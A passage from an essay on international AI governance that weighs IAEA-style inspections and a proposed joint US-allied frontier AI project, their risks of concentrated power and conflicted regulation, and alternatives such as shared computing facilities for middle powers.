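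Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. Inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and governments gave them wider powers afterwards. The IAEA can refer a country to the UN Security Council but can't shut down a reactor itself. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Still, inspections give other governments evidence to act on, and they have no such evidence for AI. Time is a more serious problem. Belfield expects that such institutions may take years or decades to build, while some supporters of California's bills think AI could begin to improve itself without human help in 2027. Governments could start earlier with a small agreement to exchange inspectors and incident reports.

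### A single joint project

Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites, and gradually merge their separate projects into a joint one. A joint project could protect model weights better than a start-up can, and its members would have less reason to race one another. Belfield thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country.

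But Forethought warns about exclusive access to the best models, and a project with no serious rival would have it. Customers could not switch to a competitor, and outside testers would have no comparable models to measure the project's against. The governments that should regulate the project would also own it. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. Belfield's inspection agency would have a milder version of the same conflict, because it would both promote and police AI research.

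The partners could reduce the danger by requiring several governments to approve each training run, with inspectors from an agency with no stake in the results. Such a project might have more people able to say no than a private company has now. But if the chips, buildings and most of the staff were in the United States, an American president could seize the project and ignore the partners' vetoes.

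Other proposals would spread the technology. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) supports a plan for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, so that they don't have to choose between "dependence and weakness". This would create another centre of power to balance the existing ones, but also another developer with a reason to hurry. Panellists in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) raised a cheaper option, in which countries share computing facilities and research hubs. Inspectors from a small country could use these to run their own tests on any model they could obtain. To examine an unreleased model, they would still need the developer's cooperation or a law that compelled it.
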